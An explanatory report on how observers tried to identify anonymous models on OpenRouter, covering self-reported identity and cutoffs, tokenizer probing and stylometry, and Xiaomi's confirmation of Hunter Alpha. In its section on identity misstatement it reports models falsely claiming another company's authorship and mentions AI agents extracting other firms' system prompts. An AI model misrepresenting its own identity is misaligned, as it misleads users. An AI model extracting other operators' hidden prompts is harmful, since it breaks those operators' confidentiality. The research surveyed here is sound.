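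Baptista wrote that Hunter Alpha's resemblance to the expected V4 had intensified the speculation but did not establish a direct connection. Neither DeepSeek nor OpenRouter had identified the developer or answered Reuters' requests for comment. Their silence is hard to interpret because OpenRouter had good reason to protect a provider's anonymity, and DeepSeek had not immediately responded to questions about V4 either.

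The article does not give the exact questions or say how often Reuters asked them. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. The May 2025 date, at least, does not seem to have been a chance answer. *Hunter Alpha Cutoff*, a blog post by AI CERTS, which sells AI certifications, reports that testers consistently got that date, although it names none of them.

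Some users took the date as evidence for DeepSeek. NDTV's *Mysterious Hunter Alpha AI Goes Viral* quotes a Reddit user who wrote, "Knowledge Cutoff is May 2025, which matches with early reports about Deepseek v4." But those reports were probably about the February update to DeepSeek's app, which DeepSeek had not called V4. Another user quoted in the article doubted that DeepSeek had made Hunter Alpha, because it seemed only about as good as Llama 3, an older model from Meta.

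### Where a model's answers about itself come from

A language model cannot count its own parameters or look up the date of its newest training document. It answers questions about itself as it answers any others, using what it learned in training and the text it has been given. A name, nationality or training cutoff that it states could come from either source.

The simplest is the system prompt. Xiaomi's *First API Call*, a guide for programmers last updated on April 22, 2026, strongly recommends a prompt that gives the model its name (MiMo), its developer (Xiaomi), today's date, and its knowledge cutoff (December 2024). A model with this prompt can answer most questions about its identity by repeating the prompt. If the operator puts in another name or date, the model will probably repeat that instead.

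Willison (2024) cautioned that system prompts influence how a model behaves but "aren't guaranteed to contain truthful information". In April 2024, programmers trying to identify an earlier anonymous model extracted what looked like its system prompt, which described the model as ChatGPT and gave its knowledge cutoff as November 2023.

Developers can also build an identity into the model through fine-tuning, a later stage of training on a smaller set of examples. If many of those examples show the model giving its name and maker, it will tend to do so even without a system prompt. A company preparing a stealth test can leave these examples out or override their effect with a system prompt.

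The last source is other models' output. The web contains many conversations in which ChatGPT or another chatbot introduces itself, and these can end up in a new model's training data. Some developers also deliberately train a model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. The new model may then pick up the stronger model's name along with its skills.

Hunter Alpha's answer about its creator probably came from a system prompt. It claimed to know only its name, parameter count and context length, and OpenRouter's description of the model opens with the same three details. The developer may well have put them in the prompt and left out everything else. If so, the chatbot's figure of a trillion parameters repeated the listing's claim and was not independent evidence for it.

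The word "only" in that answer was wrong, because the chatbot had also told Reuters that it was Chinese and when its training data ended. Those two answers could have come from training or from other lines in the prompt, and the conversation doesn't show which.

### The refusal to name a developer

The refusal was about equally likely whoever had made Hunter Alpha, because every company that runs a stealth test wants to hide its name. Zhipu had as much reason to keep its name out of Pony Alpha's answers as DeepSeek would have had with V4. The refusal should therefore not have changed anyone's estimate of who made Hunter Alpha.

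The claim to be Chinese was more useful. It made an American or European developer less likely, and it turned out to be right. But it fitted Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Xiaomi as well as it fitted DeepSeek.

### How often models misstate their identity

Hunter Alpha's replies never identified it as a DeepSeek model. Such a reply would have been weaker evidence than it sounds, because models' replies quite often name the wrong developer.

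*Just Ask* (2026) describes using AI agents to extract system prompts from other companies' models. Of the 41 models it evaluated, 11 (26.8%) claimed at some point to come from a different organization. Five claimed to be OpenAI's, four DeepSeek's and four Anthropic's, with some naming more than one company depending on the technique the agents used. The four that claimed to be DeepSeek's came from Arcee, Prime Intellect, StepFun and TNG Tech. Arcee and Prime Intellect are American, so a model can also be wrong about which country it comes from.

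Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, tested 16 models more systematically, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5. They wrote 12 prompts that ask about identity indirectly. One asks how a museum label about the model would finish the phrase "This creation was developed by". In another, the user plays a film detective who must point at the organization responsible. Most came with a system prompt that said only that the model was a helpful assistant. They used each prompt to start ten conversations with each model, for a total of 120 per model, or 90 for models that could not read the three prompts with images. If the model dodged the question, an AI agent followed up to three times, more directly each time.

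A second AI model then judged each conversation. The stricter of two scores counted only false claims that a model made directly and in the first person. MiniMax-M2.5 made such claims in 82% of its conversations, Qwen3.5-Plus in 74% and Step-3.5-Flash in 66%. GPT-5.4 Nano, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 3.3 made almost none. The wrong answers mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

The rate could differ greatly between versions of the same model. It fell from 61% for Kimi K2.5 to 11% for Kimi K2.6, and from 74% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% for its successor. Krishna and Jain suggest that the developers may have strengthened identity training, but they did not test this.

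These figures do not measure how often a model gets its name wrong in normal use. Krishna and Jain chose prompts to cause mistakes, and they expected models to do adequately when a user simply asks. The role-play in some prompts may also have encouraged the models to make things up. Krishna and Jain checked a sample of the judge's decisions by hand and found that the judge did not consistently separate direct false claims from hedged ones.

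Direct questions get better results from at least some models. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports tests of four reasoning models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. None gave its exact model name, but they named the right family in 314 of 320 trials. In the other six, OpenAI's two models misidentified themselves four times and refused to answer twice. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which do not write out a chain of thought, gave much less certain answers about their identity.

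The 2025 result is not a strong reason to trust Hunter Alpha's answers, even though Hunter Alpha was also a reasoning model and Reuters seems to have asked it plainly. Unlike the companies in that study, Hunter Alpha's developer had a reason to hide its identity, and it could have shaped any of the answers that Reuters received.

### Stated and measured cutoffs

A stated cutoff is the date a model or its developer gives. A measured cutoff comes from testing the model on events from different months to find where its knowledge runs out. The two can be more than a year apart.

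*Dated Data* (2024) describes an early way to measure a model's cutoff. The method calculates how well the model predicts texts from successive months. For models trained on a dataset called the Pile, the predictions got worse for news articles from early 2020 onward. The Pile's last batch from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, also dates from early 2020. The method needs the probabilities the model assigns to words, so it does not work on a model that returns only its replies.

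Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, tested models with questions instead. They collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a DeepSeek model draft some 8,400 questions from them, and kept 1,713 after checking them by hand, or about seven for each week of news. Each question had to be about something nobody could have predicted, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024. The models could answer "I don't know".

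The DeepSeek model also graded the answers from 0 to 2 by how well they matched the correct one, and its grades agreed closely with those of two human raters on a sample of 500 questions. An algorithm then sorted the scores by date and looked for points where the average changed. It applied a penalty for each extra point, so it marked only changes that were large enough. The researchers counted refusals separately, because developers may train a model to decline questions about events after its official cutoff even if it could answer them.

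The results for some of the models show how far the dates can differ:

| Model | Date from the developer | Date the model stated | Measured drops in knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | None | September 2023 | July 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | None | October 2023 | July 2024 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | None | July 2024 | July 2024 |
| GLM-4.5 | None | June 2024 | March 2024, January 2025 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | None | December 2023 | February 2023, July 2024 |
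| Grok 4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

The three DeepSeek models gave different cutoff dates, although their knowledge ended in the same month. Two of the dates were nine or ten months too early. V3-0324 gave September 2023, and its scores also fell somewhat in that month, which may explain its answer. Pęzik and colleagues think such partial drops may come from different phases of training. Still, someone comparing the models by their stated cutoffs could have concluded that three different companies made them.

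Models from different companies can also give the same date. In the full results, six models from Amazon, DeepSeek, OpenAI, Mistral and xAI gave October 2023. Measured dates can also match, as they did for DeepSeek and Mistral, where both were July 2024. One possible reason is that developers use the same public web archives, and copies downloaded at the same time end at the same point.

Measuring a model's knowledge cutoff also has limits. A model can guess the winner of a tennis match half the time without having been trained on any report of it. The cutoff can also differ by subject. According to *FinCutBench* (2026), a model's knowledge of finance varies with the company and the type of fact. But such a test at least checks the model's knowledge, and a developer cannot change the result just by writing a date in the system prompt.

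### The cutoffs of Xiaomi's models and Hunter Alpha

Xiaomi gave December 2024 as the cutoff of MiMo-V2-Flash, the model it had released three months before Hunter Alpha appeared. The date is in the recommended system prompt on the model's information page, which the hosting company FriendliAI has copied. Hunter Alpha's stated cutoff differed from this by five months, but the difference was not evidence against Xiaomi being its developer, because developers update their training data between models. For example, DeepSeek had just moved its chatbot's cutoff forward by ten months.

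Xiaomi published MiMo-V2-Pro's size, context window and prices at release, but not its knowledge cutoff. Later lists give the cutoff as May 2025. That would match Hunter Alpha's answer to Reuters, but the lists may repeat the model's own answers.

In Xiaomi's programming guide, the sample prompt for MiMo-V2.5-Pro, which came out in April 2026, still gives the model's cutoff as December 2024. A later copy of Xiaomi's *First API Call* does the same for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from September. Both prompts also give the current date as December 16, 2025, before either model existed, so the text looks like a leftover from MiMo-V2-Flash. A model run with this prompt will give December 2024 as its cutoff, whatever its training data contained. If Hunter Alpha's prompt had included the same line, it would probably have given Reuters that date too, and its answer would not have matched DeepSeek's.

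Nobody seems to have published a measurement of Hunter Alpha's knowledge cutoff. AI CERTS notes that OpenRouter's page did not confirm the May 2025 date and recommends checking it against the model's answers about later events, but reports no such check. The model was free, and the test would have been easy to run. A tester could have turned off web search, asked about a few dozen unexpected events from each month of 2025, and noted when the correct answers stopped.

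A sharp drop in some other month would have shown that the stated date was unreliable and weakened the link to DeepSeek. A drop around May would have confirmed the date, but a tester would still have needed to run the same questions on DeepSeek's chatbot, because its matching date was also self-reported. V4 itself was not available for comparison until April.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much a shared cutoff should change someone's mind. It starts with the odds that DeepSeek made the model before the cutoff is known, called the prior odds, and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio:

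posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance that the model would output "May 2025" if DeepSeek had made it, divided by the chance of the same output if someone else had made it. The numbers below are illustrative.

Suppose the model is Chinese and seven laboratories could have made it. DeepSeek gets a prior probability of 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, and the other six get 12.5% each. Suppose also that a DeepSeek model would have a 60% chance of giving May 2025 as its data cutoff. That is well below 100% because V4 might have newer data than the February chatbot, or might give the wrong date.

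If none of the other laboratories used that date, their models might still state it 5% of the time by accident. The likelihood ratio would then be 60 ÷ 5 = 12. This would raise the odds that the model is DeepSeek's from 1:3 to 12:3, or from a probability of 25% to 80%.

If three of the six also use May 2025, their models would state it 60% of the time, as DeepSeek's would. The average chance for a model from another laboratory becomes (3 × 60% + 3 × 5%) ÷ 6 = 32.5%. The likelihood ratio falls to 60 ÷ 32.5, or about 1.8, and the probability for DeepSeek rises only from 25% to 38%.

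| Other laboratories that use May 2025 | Likelihood ratio | Probability that DeepSeek made the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 6 | 12 | 80% |
| 1 of 6 | 4.2 | 59% |
| 3 of 6 | 1.8 | 38% |
| 6 of 6 | 1 | 25% |

If one rival has the same date, the probability falls from 80% to 59%. If all six share it, the cutoff provides no evidence. The result also depends on the 60% chance that DeepSeek V4 would state May 2025. If that chance were 30%, the top row would fall from 80% to 67%.

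Any prior estimate of how likely Hunter Alpha was to be a DeepSeek model has to leave out the chatbot's stated cutoff. Someone who already leaned toward DeepSeek because "its answers sound like DeepSeek's" would be counting the same evidence twice. The estimate can include the specification match, but rival models could have the same specifications.

In March, nobody outside the companies could tell which row of the table was right. DeepSeek's date was public because its app had millions of users and reporters had written about the update, but an unreleased model from another laboratory had no public date to compare. This made May 2025 look more distinctive than it was. The top row turned out to be wrong, because Hunter Alpha was a rival's model and gave that date.

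## Reasoning style and token counts as evidence of origin

Changing how a model reasons, or how its tokenizer splits text, takes a developer more work than changing what the model says when asked who made it. Two engineers in Reuters' first story on Hunter Alpha relied on this kind of evidence and reached opposite conclusions.

### Dewhurst's and Ozkul's analyses

Daniel Dewhurst had noticed that Hunter Alpha's size and context window matched the V4 rumours, but saw its DeepSeek-like reasoning as stronger evidence that DeepSeek had trained it. "The chain-of-thought pattern is probably the strongest signal," Dewhurst told Baptista, adding that reasoning style is hard to disguise and usually reflects a model's training.

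Umur Ozkul thought Hunter Alpha was probably not V4. According to Baptista, Ozkul had found differences from DeepSeek's existing models in "token-related behaviour and architectural patterns".

Ozkul was right, but the article gives too little detail to judge either analysis. It includes no samples of the reasoning Dewhurst examined and doesn't say which DeepSeek model's reasoning they resembled. "Token-related behaviour" could mean how the tokenizer splits text, which would be fairly strong evidence. It could also mean how many tokens the model uses in an answer or how fast it produces them, but both vary a lot between versions of one company's models.

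The architectural patterns are even harder to interpret, because OpenRouter's users cannot see a model's architecture, though they can guess at it by timing the model's replies. AlgeriaTech writes that Hunter Alpha's response times suggested a mixture-of-experts model with a modest number of active parameters. That was correct, but the same description also fits DeepSeek-V3, GLM-5 and MiMo-V2-Flash.

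Another weakness of Ozkul's comparison was that it used DeepSeek's existing models, while the theory was that Hunter Alpha was a new one. The MODEL1 code had already suggested that DeepSeek was preparing a different architecture, so V4 might have differed from V3.2 in the same ways that Hunter Alpha did.

Neither engineer appears to have published a method or data. Hunter Alpha either was V4 or wasn't, so one of the two had to be right, and Ozkul's correct conclusion alone is only weak evidence that the analysis was good.

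### What a chain of thought can show

Dewhurst had good reason to look at the reasoning. Developers usually train a reasoning model on worked solutions and then reward it mainly for correct answers, which leaves it fairly free to develop its own reasoning habits. It may restate every question before starting, or check the same sum three times. These habits show up across many prompts, and adding a false name to the system prompt does not remove them. To hide them, the developer would have to retrain the model, rewrite the reasoning before users see it, or not show it at all.

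But a reasoning style reflects training data and methods, and other companies can use the same ones. The most direct way to reproduce R1's style is distillation. Any laboratory with enough computers can download R1, collect its chains of thought and train a new model on them, and that model may well reason like R1.

Developers can also distil models whose weights are secret by sending them large numbers of questions. In 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this to Claude. The *‘DeepSeek’ directory*, a bibliography on the writer Gwern's website, reports more than 16 million conversations from more than 24,000 fake accounts. If the accusation is correct, models from these three companies may resemble one another because they all learned from Claude, even if none copied another.

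Models from two laboratories can also develop similar reasoning styles because both laboratories followed the same published training method. People also take their methods with them when they change jobs, as the head of Xiaomi's team did when moving from DeepSeek.

Dewhurst's general claim could therefore be true without showing that DeepSeek made Hunter Alpha. The model's reasoning may have closely reflected its training, but Xiaomi could have trained it much as DeepSeek would have. To tell the companies apart, someone would have needed to show that the style was common in DeepSeek's models and rare in those of other Chinese laboratories. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison in March, so it isn't clear how strong the resemblance was.

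### Identifying a model from its writing

Research supports the idea that models have recognizable styles. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a text-embedding model, which converts text into a list of numbers, to predict whether a text came from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini or DeepSeek. On text it had not seen in training, the classifier was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Much of the difference between the models was in word choice. The patterns remained after another model rewrote, translated or summarized the text.

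*Your Large Language Models are Leaving Fingerprints* found similar differences in how often models use certain words and grammatical forms. Models in the same family often had similar patterns, as the LLaMA models with 13 billion and 65 billion parameters did. Stealth models are usually unreleased, but a classifier trained on V3.2 might have recognized V4 if V4 had kept V3.2's habits.

The 97.1% figure applies only when one of the five models wrote the text. A classifier of this kind cannot output "none of these", so it will attribute a sixth model's writing to whichever of the five it most resembles. If someone had run it on Hunter Alpha's text with DeepSeek as the only Chinese candidate, a result of "DeepSeek" would have been unsurprising and nearly worthless as evidence of the model's origin.

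A later case shows the problem with real data. Ox Alpha was an anonymous model that Zhipu tested on OpenRouter in August 2026. While its origin was still unknown, Petrovic (2026), in *Ox Alpha is GLM*, compared its writing with that of five known models, using the ordinary file-compression program gzip. Compression saves space by storing repeated patterns only once. Two texts with many patterns in common therefore take up less space when compressed together. The measure, called normalized compression distance, is

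NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) ÷ max(C(x), C(y))

where C is the compressed length. Suppose that two texts compress to 1,000 and 1,200 bytes. If they compress to 1,900 bytes together, the distance is (1,900 − 1,000) ÷ 1,200 = 0.75. If they come to 2,100 bytes, they have less in common, and the distance is 0.92.

Petrovic gathered 293 reference texts, which were the five models' answers to 60 prompts for essays, code, emails, dialogue and poetry. Ox Alpha answered 13 of the same prompts and one new one. For each of its 14 answers, the five closest reference texts voted on the author:

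| Model | Ox Alpha answers attributed to it |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1 |

GLM-5.3 also came first when the method counted votes from three, seven or nine texts. A classifier choosing at random would give it seven or more of the 14 answers only about 1% of the time, so the method probably detected something. But it attributed half of the answers to American companies' models, and the reference set had no models from DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Moonshot or Alibaba. The test found that Ox Alpha wrote more like GLM-5.3 than like four American models, which is a much weaker claim than the article's title.

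### Fingerprints that need a reference model

Other methods aim to identify an exact model. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) fingerprints a model by how often it gives each possible one-token answer. The method is meant to let customers of aggregators and resellers check that they are getting the model they asked for, which they otherwise have no technical means of doing.

*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2026) describes a geometric way to identify a model. Before a model picks its next token, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Each list of scores is a point in a high-dimensional space, and all of one model's points lie on the surface of a particular ellipse. The ellipse's shape and position depend on the model's parameters, so it can act as a signature. The method needs the scores, which a user who receives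 only text does not have.

Both methods would also have been hard to use on Hunter Alpha, because even an exact fingerprint needs a known model for comparison. Neither V4 nor MiMo-V2-Pro was publicly available while Hunter Alpha was anonymous.

Hidden instructions can also change a model's fingerprint. *We Fed Claude Code's System Prompt to GPT*, a blog post by the company Tosea, describes 5,660 simple requests, such as to pick something at random. Models answered them with and without the long system prompts that coding tools add, including a 6,651-token prompt from Claude Code. The added prompts moved the distribution of answers by as much as 0.46 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), a difference large enough that Tosea would normally take it as a sign of another model. A stealth model is likely to have a hidden prompt too, so it may not behave like the same model under its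 real name.

### How token counts reveal a tokenizer

Token counts are a steadier clue than writing style because a system prompt does not change the tokenizer. Most developers build their vocabularies with byte-pair encoding, which starts with very small pieces of text and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs most often in a text sample. Different samples and settings produce different vocabularies. A sample with a lot of Chinese, for instance, will give common Chinese phrases their own tokens.

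Developers tend to keep a tokenizer's vocabulary for a long time because a model learns what each token means during training, and a company that changes the vocabulary has to train the model on the new tokens. Many companies also publish their tokenizers with their models' weights, and anyone can run these tokenizers on an ordinary computer.

To identify an anonymous model's tokenizer, a tester can do the following:

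1. Send a short base prompt and note how many input tokens the service reports.
2. Send the same prompt with a probe string added at the end, and note the new count.
3. Subtract the first count from the second. The difference is the number of tokens in the probe.
4. Run the probe through the public tokenizers of likely developers and see which give the same number.
5. Repeat with other probes until only one tokenizer still fits.

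The reported count includes any hidden system prompt and the formatting around the user's message. These add the same number of tokens each time, so the subtraction removes them.

The base prompt's count of 40 tokens is invented for this example, but davedean measured the differences for Pony Alpha in February 2026 and got the counts in the last three columns from public tokenizers.

| Probe added to the base prompt | Reported total | Difference | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5 | GLM-4 |
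|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 123456789012345 | 49 | 9 | 5 | 15 | 9 |
| "Hello world" in Russian | 43 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| A long web address | 53 | 13 | 15 | 13 | 13 |

The token count for the Russian greeting rules out Qwen2.5, the count for the web address rules out DeepSeek-V3, and the count for the number rules out both. The number's counts suggest that DeepSeek's tokenizer groups digits in threes while Qwen's treats each digit separately. Only GLM-4's tokenizer fits all three probes.

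The most useful probes are special tokens, markers that a developer adds to the vocabulary to show the model where a text or message begins. A tokenizer that contains the marker counts it as one token, while any other tokenizer treats it as ordinary characters and splits it into several.

### The Pony Alpha test

Davedean tried 17 probes on Pony Alpha and compared the counts with four public tokenizers. GLM-4's matched 16 times, which seems decisive, but the others matched 10 or 11 times despite coming from unrelated companies. Short English phrases and simple code often come to the same number of tokens in any modern vocabulary. On six of the probes, all four tokenizers gave the same count, so those six could not help to choose between them. Leaving them out makes the difference clearer:

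| Tokenizer | Matches on all 17 probes | Matches on the 11 that differed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 | 16 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 | 11 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10 | 4 |
| Llama 3 | 10 | 4 |

The special tokens gave the clearest results. Pony Alpha split a pair of markers from GLM models into two tokens, as GLM-4's tokenizer did, while the other tokenizers split it into six to eight. DeepSeek's start-of-text marker is one token in DeepSeek's own vocabulary but took 11 on Pony Alpha, which was by itself good evidence against the popular guess that DeepSeek had made the model.

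Pony Alpha's token counts matched GLM-4's except on a string of three emoji, which took Pony Alpha seven tokens instead of nine. Davedean suggested that Zhipu had slightly updated the tokenizer and took this as a sign of a newer model. That may be right, but a different company could have produced the same result by adapting GLM-4's vocabulary.

Davedean was careful not to overstate the token counts, which pointed to a family of tokenizers but could not have distinguished GLM-5 from a hypothetical GLM-4.8. Davedean went from "a tokenizer very similar to GLM-4" to "probably GLM-5" by also relying on reports that GLM-5 was due in February and on users' praise for Pony Alpha's answers. Zhipu soon confirmed that Pony Alpha was GLM-5.

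### Ox Alpha

By August 2026 this kind of testing had become more elaborate. Ox Alpha appeared on August 20 and accepted text, images and video. OpenRouter's *Ox Alpha* page listed a context window the same size as Hunter Alpha's.

The researcher Ben Davis published a set of tests the next day. Li Jia (李佳) described them for a Chinese financial news site in *神秘AI模型编程测试超越GPT-5.6和Claude，技术特征指向智谱未发布新模型* ("Mystery AI model beats GPT-5.6 and Claude in coding tests, with technical features pointing to an unreleased Zhipu model"). On each of 25 prompts, Ox Alpha's token count was exactly 75 higher than GLM-5.3's. The extra tokens presumably came from hidden text around each prompt.

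Davis considered video the best evidence. Models that accept video also turn it into tokens, and developers sample the frames in different ways. On four test clips, Ox Alpha used exactly as many tokens as Zhipu's GLM-5V-Turbo. Both used about 147 tokens per second of video regardless of the frame rate and adjusted the count to the resolution of each frame. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, Xiaomi's MiMo v2.5 and Zhipu's older GLM-4.6V behaved differently.

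Davis treated Xiaomi's MiMo v2.5 as a main rival candidate, but MiMo v2.5 accepts audio and Ox Alpha refused it, which counted against a match. Davis also found that Ox Alpha used about 1.3 emoji per thousand characters, close to the rate of GLM and Qwen models, while Claude, GPT-5.6 and Grok used almost none. Token counts then distinguished Zhipu's GLM models from Alibaba's Qwen models, which emoji use could not do. Davis was "99% certain" that Ox Alpha was a GLM model.

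A larger set of probes gave the same result. *Jonathan Turner* (2026), by the AI browser maker Tabbit, summarizes an August 25 article in which Turner collected other people's measurements. Ox Alpha's token counts matched GLM-5.3's on all 50 test strings. The closest models outside the GLM family were MiMo with 18 matches, Gemini with 11, and DeepSeek and Kimi with 9 each. Turner had not repeated the tests, and Tabbit could not recheck the original article, so these numbers are less reliable than Davis's.

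On August 22, *A free AI model is winning over developers* (Constantin, 2026) said that Zhipu was the leading guess for Ox Alpha's developer, but that another analysis of the tokenizer pointed to Microsoft's MAI models. *Хто стоїть за новою ШІ «стелс-моделлю» Ox Alpha* ("Who is behind the new AI 'stealth model' Ox Alpha"; Сизов [Sizov], 2026) reported that the technology site Wccftech had first favoured GLM and then added an update about MAI. On Reddit, one post argued that Ox Alpha could not be Chinese and another was highly confident that it was. Neither Constantin nor Sizov gives the token counts behind the MAI theory, so it is impossible to tell where that analysis went wrong.

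### Why a shared vocabulary does not identify the operator

Fifty matches out of 50 are strong evidence that Ox Alpha and GLM-5.3 had the same vocabulary, or nearly the same one. More matches would have made this slightly more certain, but would not have shown who was running the model. Zhipu publishes its models' weights and tokenizers, so another company could download a GLM model, train it further and offer it anonymously. It could also build a new model with GLM's vocabulary to save the work of creating one.

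The video token counts suggested that Ox Alpha also shared the part of GLM-5V-Turbo that processes video. According to Tabbit, Turner reported that Ox Alpha's servers returned the same error messages and numerical codes as the public GLM-5.3 service. A company running a downloaded copy of the model on its own software would be unlikely to reproduce these, but one quietly reselling Zhipu's service might pass them along. Turner concluded that Ox Alpha was a GLM-family model running on Zhipu's serving software, but did not name a developer.

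The specific product was also unknown. GLM-5.3 had a million-token context window but accepted only text, while GLM-5V-Turbo could process images and video but had a window of 200,000 tokens. Ox Alpha had the longer window and accepted video, so it was not the public version of either model.

On August 27, Zhipu confirmed that Ox Alpha was part of its GLM series and released the weights, according to TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026). Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026) reports that Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, said Chinese-made chips had handled every request during the test, a detail that token counts could not have revealed.

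### Whether anyone tested Hunter Alpha's tokenizer

Davedean's method was public a month before Hunter Alpha appeared, and Hunter Alpha was free to use. The tokenizers for DeepSeek and MiMo-V2-Flash were both available to download. A programmer could have compared the three models this way in an afternoon, but no one seems to have published such a test. Ozkul's phrase "token-related behaviour" may refer to one, but Baptista's article includes no details.

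Two later accounts mention tokenizer evidence, but they disagree about what it showed. Stewart (2026), in *The Xiaomi Hunter Alpha Mystery*, writes that "token matching" and the model's behaviour had been pointing to Xiaomi for 48 hours before the announcement. AlgeriaTech writes that the vocabulary differed from those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and resembled those of Chinese models, but that nobody guessed Xiaomi. Neither account names a tester or gives token counts.

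Press coverage before the announcement did not name Xiaomi as a candidate, which is hard to reconcile with Stewart's version. AlgeriaTech's version fits that coverage better, but the site is careless with numbers. It reports that Hunter Alpha produced 563.8 billion tokens in 1.27 million requests, or about 444,000 tokens per reply, above the 32,000 that Stewart gives as MiMo-V2-Pro's maximum.

The Ox Alpha figures suggest that a token-count test could have distinguished the two companies' models. MiMo's tokenizer matched Ox Alpha's counts on 18 of the 50 strings, and DeepSeek's matched on 9. If Tabbit's numbers are correct, MiMo's and DeepSeek's counts differed on at least nine strings. Those strings would have been good for testing Hunter Alpha, as long as Xiaomi's vocabulary had not changed much between March and August.

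A close match with MiMo-V2-Flash would have made Xiaomi a leading candidate, although a tester would have had to check that no other company used the same vocabulary. A mismatch with DeepSeek-V3.2 would have counted against DeepSeek without ruling it out, because DeepSeek might have changed the tokenizer for a major new version. A tester would also have had to think of including MiMo. Davedean's four candidates in February were GLM, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama, so running the same script on Hunter Alpha would not have compared it with any Xiaomi model.

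## How Xiaomi confirmed authorship on March 18

On March 18, a week after Hunter Alpha appeared, Xiaomi's MiMo team launched a new flagship model, MiMo-V2-Pro. In its announcement, Xiaomi described Hunter Alpha as an "early internal test build of MiMo-V2-Pro".

### The order of events

Baptista's first Reuters story, dated March 18, treated the developer as unknown. The MiMo team's statement came afterward, and *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4* (Baptista, 2026) reported it under the same date. Neither story gives the time of the statement. The first story probably did not prompt the statement, because Xiaomi launched the model with prices, benchmark results and a free offer arranged with five agent frameworks, which would have taken more than a few hours to prepare.

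Luo Fuli, the head of the MiMo team, then described the launch on X as an unplanned "quiet ambush", because the industry had moved from chatbots to agents so fast that "even we barely believed it". Reuters dates the post to Thursday, March 19. The post is not in what appears to be the earliest version of Reuters' second story, but RTHK's *Xiaomi admits being behind mystery AI model 'ambush'* (2026) quoted it at 12:45 p.m. Hong Kong time that day. The fullest version of the Reuters story, *Mystery AI Model Was Xiaomi's, Not DeepSeek's* (2026), also covers Thursday's share trading, although the page is still dated Wednesday.

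Some sources, such as CnTechPost's *Xiaomi releases trillion-parameter AI model to target complex agent workflows*, date the launch itself to Thursday, March 19. The time difference probably explains this. Beijing was 12 hours ahead of New York, so anything Xiaomi published early on Thursday in China came out on Wednesday in the United States. But Reuters filed its story from Beijing and still wrote "Wednesday", so Xiaomi may instead have identified the model late that evening and formally launched it the next day.

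### Evidence beyond Xiaomi's word

OpenRouter added a note to Hunter Alpha's page saying that the model "was an early testing version of MiMo-V2-Pro", with a link to the official release. This is good corroboration because OpenRouter had forwarded every request to the developer's servers and knew who owned them.

OpenRouter also amended Healer Alpha's page to identify the model as an early version of MiMo-V2-Omni, which Xiaomi released alongside MiMo-V2-Pro and a speech generator called MiMo-V2-TTS. OpenRouter's *MiMo-V2-Omni* (2026) lists the same context window as Healer Alpha's, about 262,000 tokens, and the same ability to process images, video and audio. Xiaomi's announcement of MiMo-V2-Pro does not mention Healer Alpha, so OpenRouter is the clearest source for its identity.

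Hunter Alpha's specifications match MiMo-V2-Pro's less closely. Both models had about a trillion parameters and a million-token context window. But Hunter Alpha's page still lists image input, while Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2-Pro* (2026) lists the released model as text-only. Xiaomi may have removed image input before the launch, or Hunter Alpha's page may have been wrong from the start. Given OpenRouter's note, the mismatch is not a serious reason to doubt Xiaomi.

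Outsiders could not check the parameter count in March because Xiaomi had not released MiMo-V2-Pro's weights. According to VentureBeat, Luo said the company would open-source a version once the models were "stable enough to deserve it". In April, Xiaomi published the weights of the successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, which has 1.02 trillion parameters. This shows the MiMo team was building models on that scale, but it doesn't prove Hunter Alpha's size.

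### How MiMo-V2-Pro works and what it costs

MiMo-V2-Pro has just over a trillion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token. Both numbers are about three times those of MiMo-V2-Flash. The 42 billion is also more than the roughly 32 billion rumoured for V4, but Hunter Alpha's page had not given its active parameter count, so nobody could have used the difference as a clue.

The model saves computation on long texts with what Xiaomi calls hybrid attention. Attention lets each token in a language model draw on earlier ones. With full attention, a token can draw on everything before it, so computation grows quickly as the text gets longer. Sliding-window attention needs less computation because it covers only a limited stretch of recent text. MiMo-V2-Pro combines the two, using seven sliding-window layers for each full-attention layer, compared with five in MiMo-V2-Flash.

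The ratio has a large effect on memory. As a model writes, it stores data about earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to process them again. A sliding-window layer stores data only about recent tokens, so in a very long text the full-attention layers hold almost all the stored data. If one layer in eight uses full attention, the model needs roughly an eighth of the memory it would need if every layer did. Xiaomi's *Full-Pipeline Inference Optimization for MiMo-V2.5 Series* reports a roughly sevenfold saving in both memory and computation for the next generation of models. Such a saving helps explain how Xiaomi could afford to offer a model with a million-token window free for a week.

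MiMo-V2-Pro also has a small extra layer for multi-token prediction, which proposes several tokens at once so that the model can write faster.

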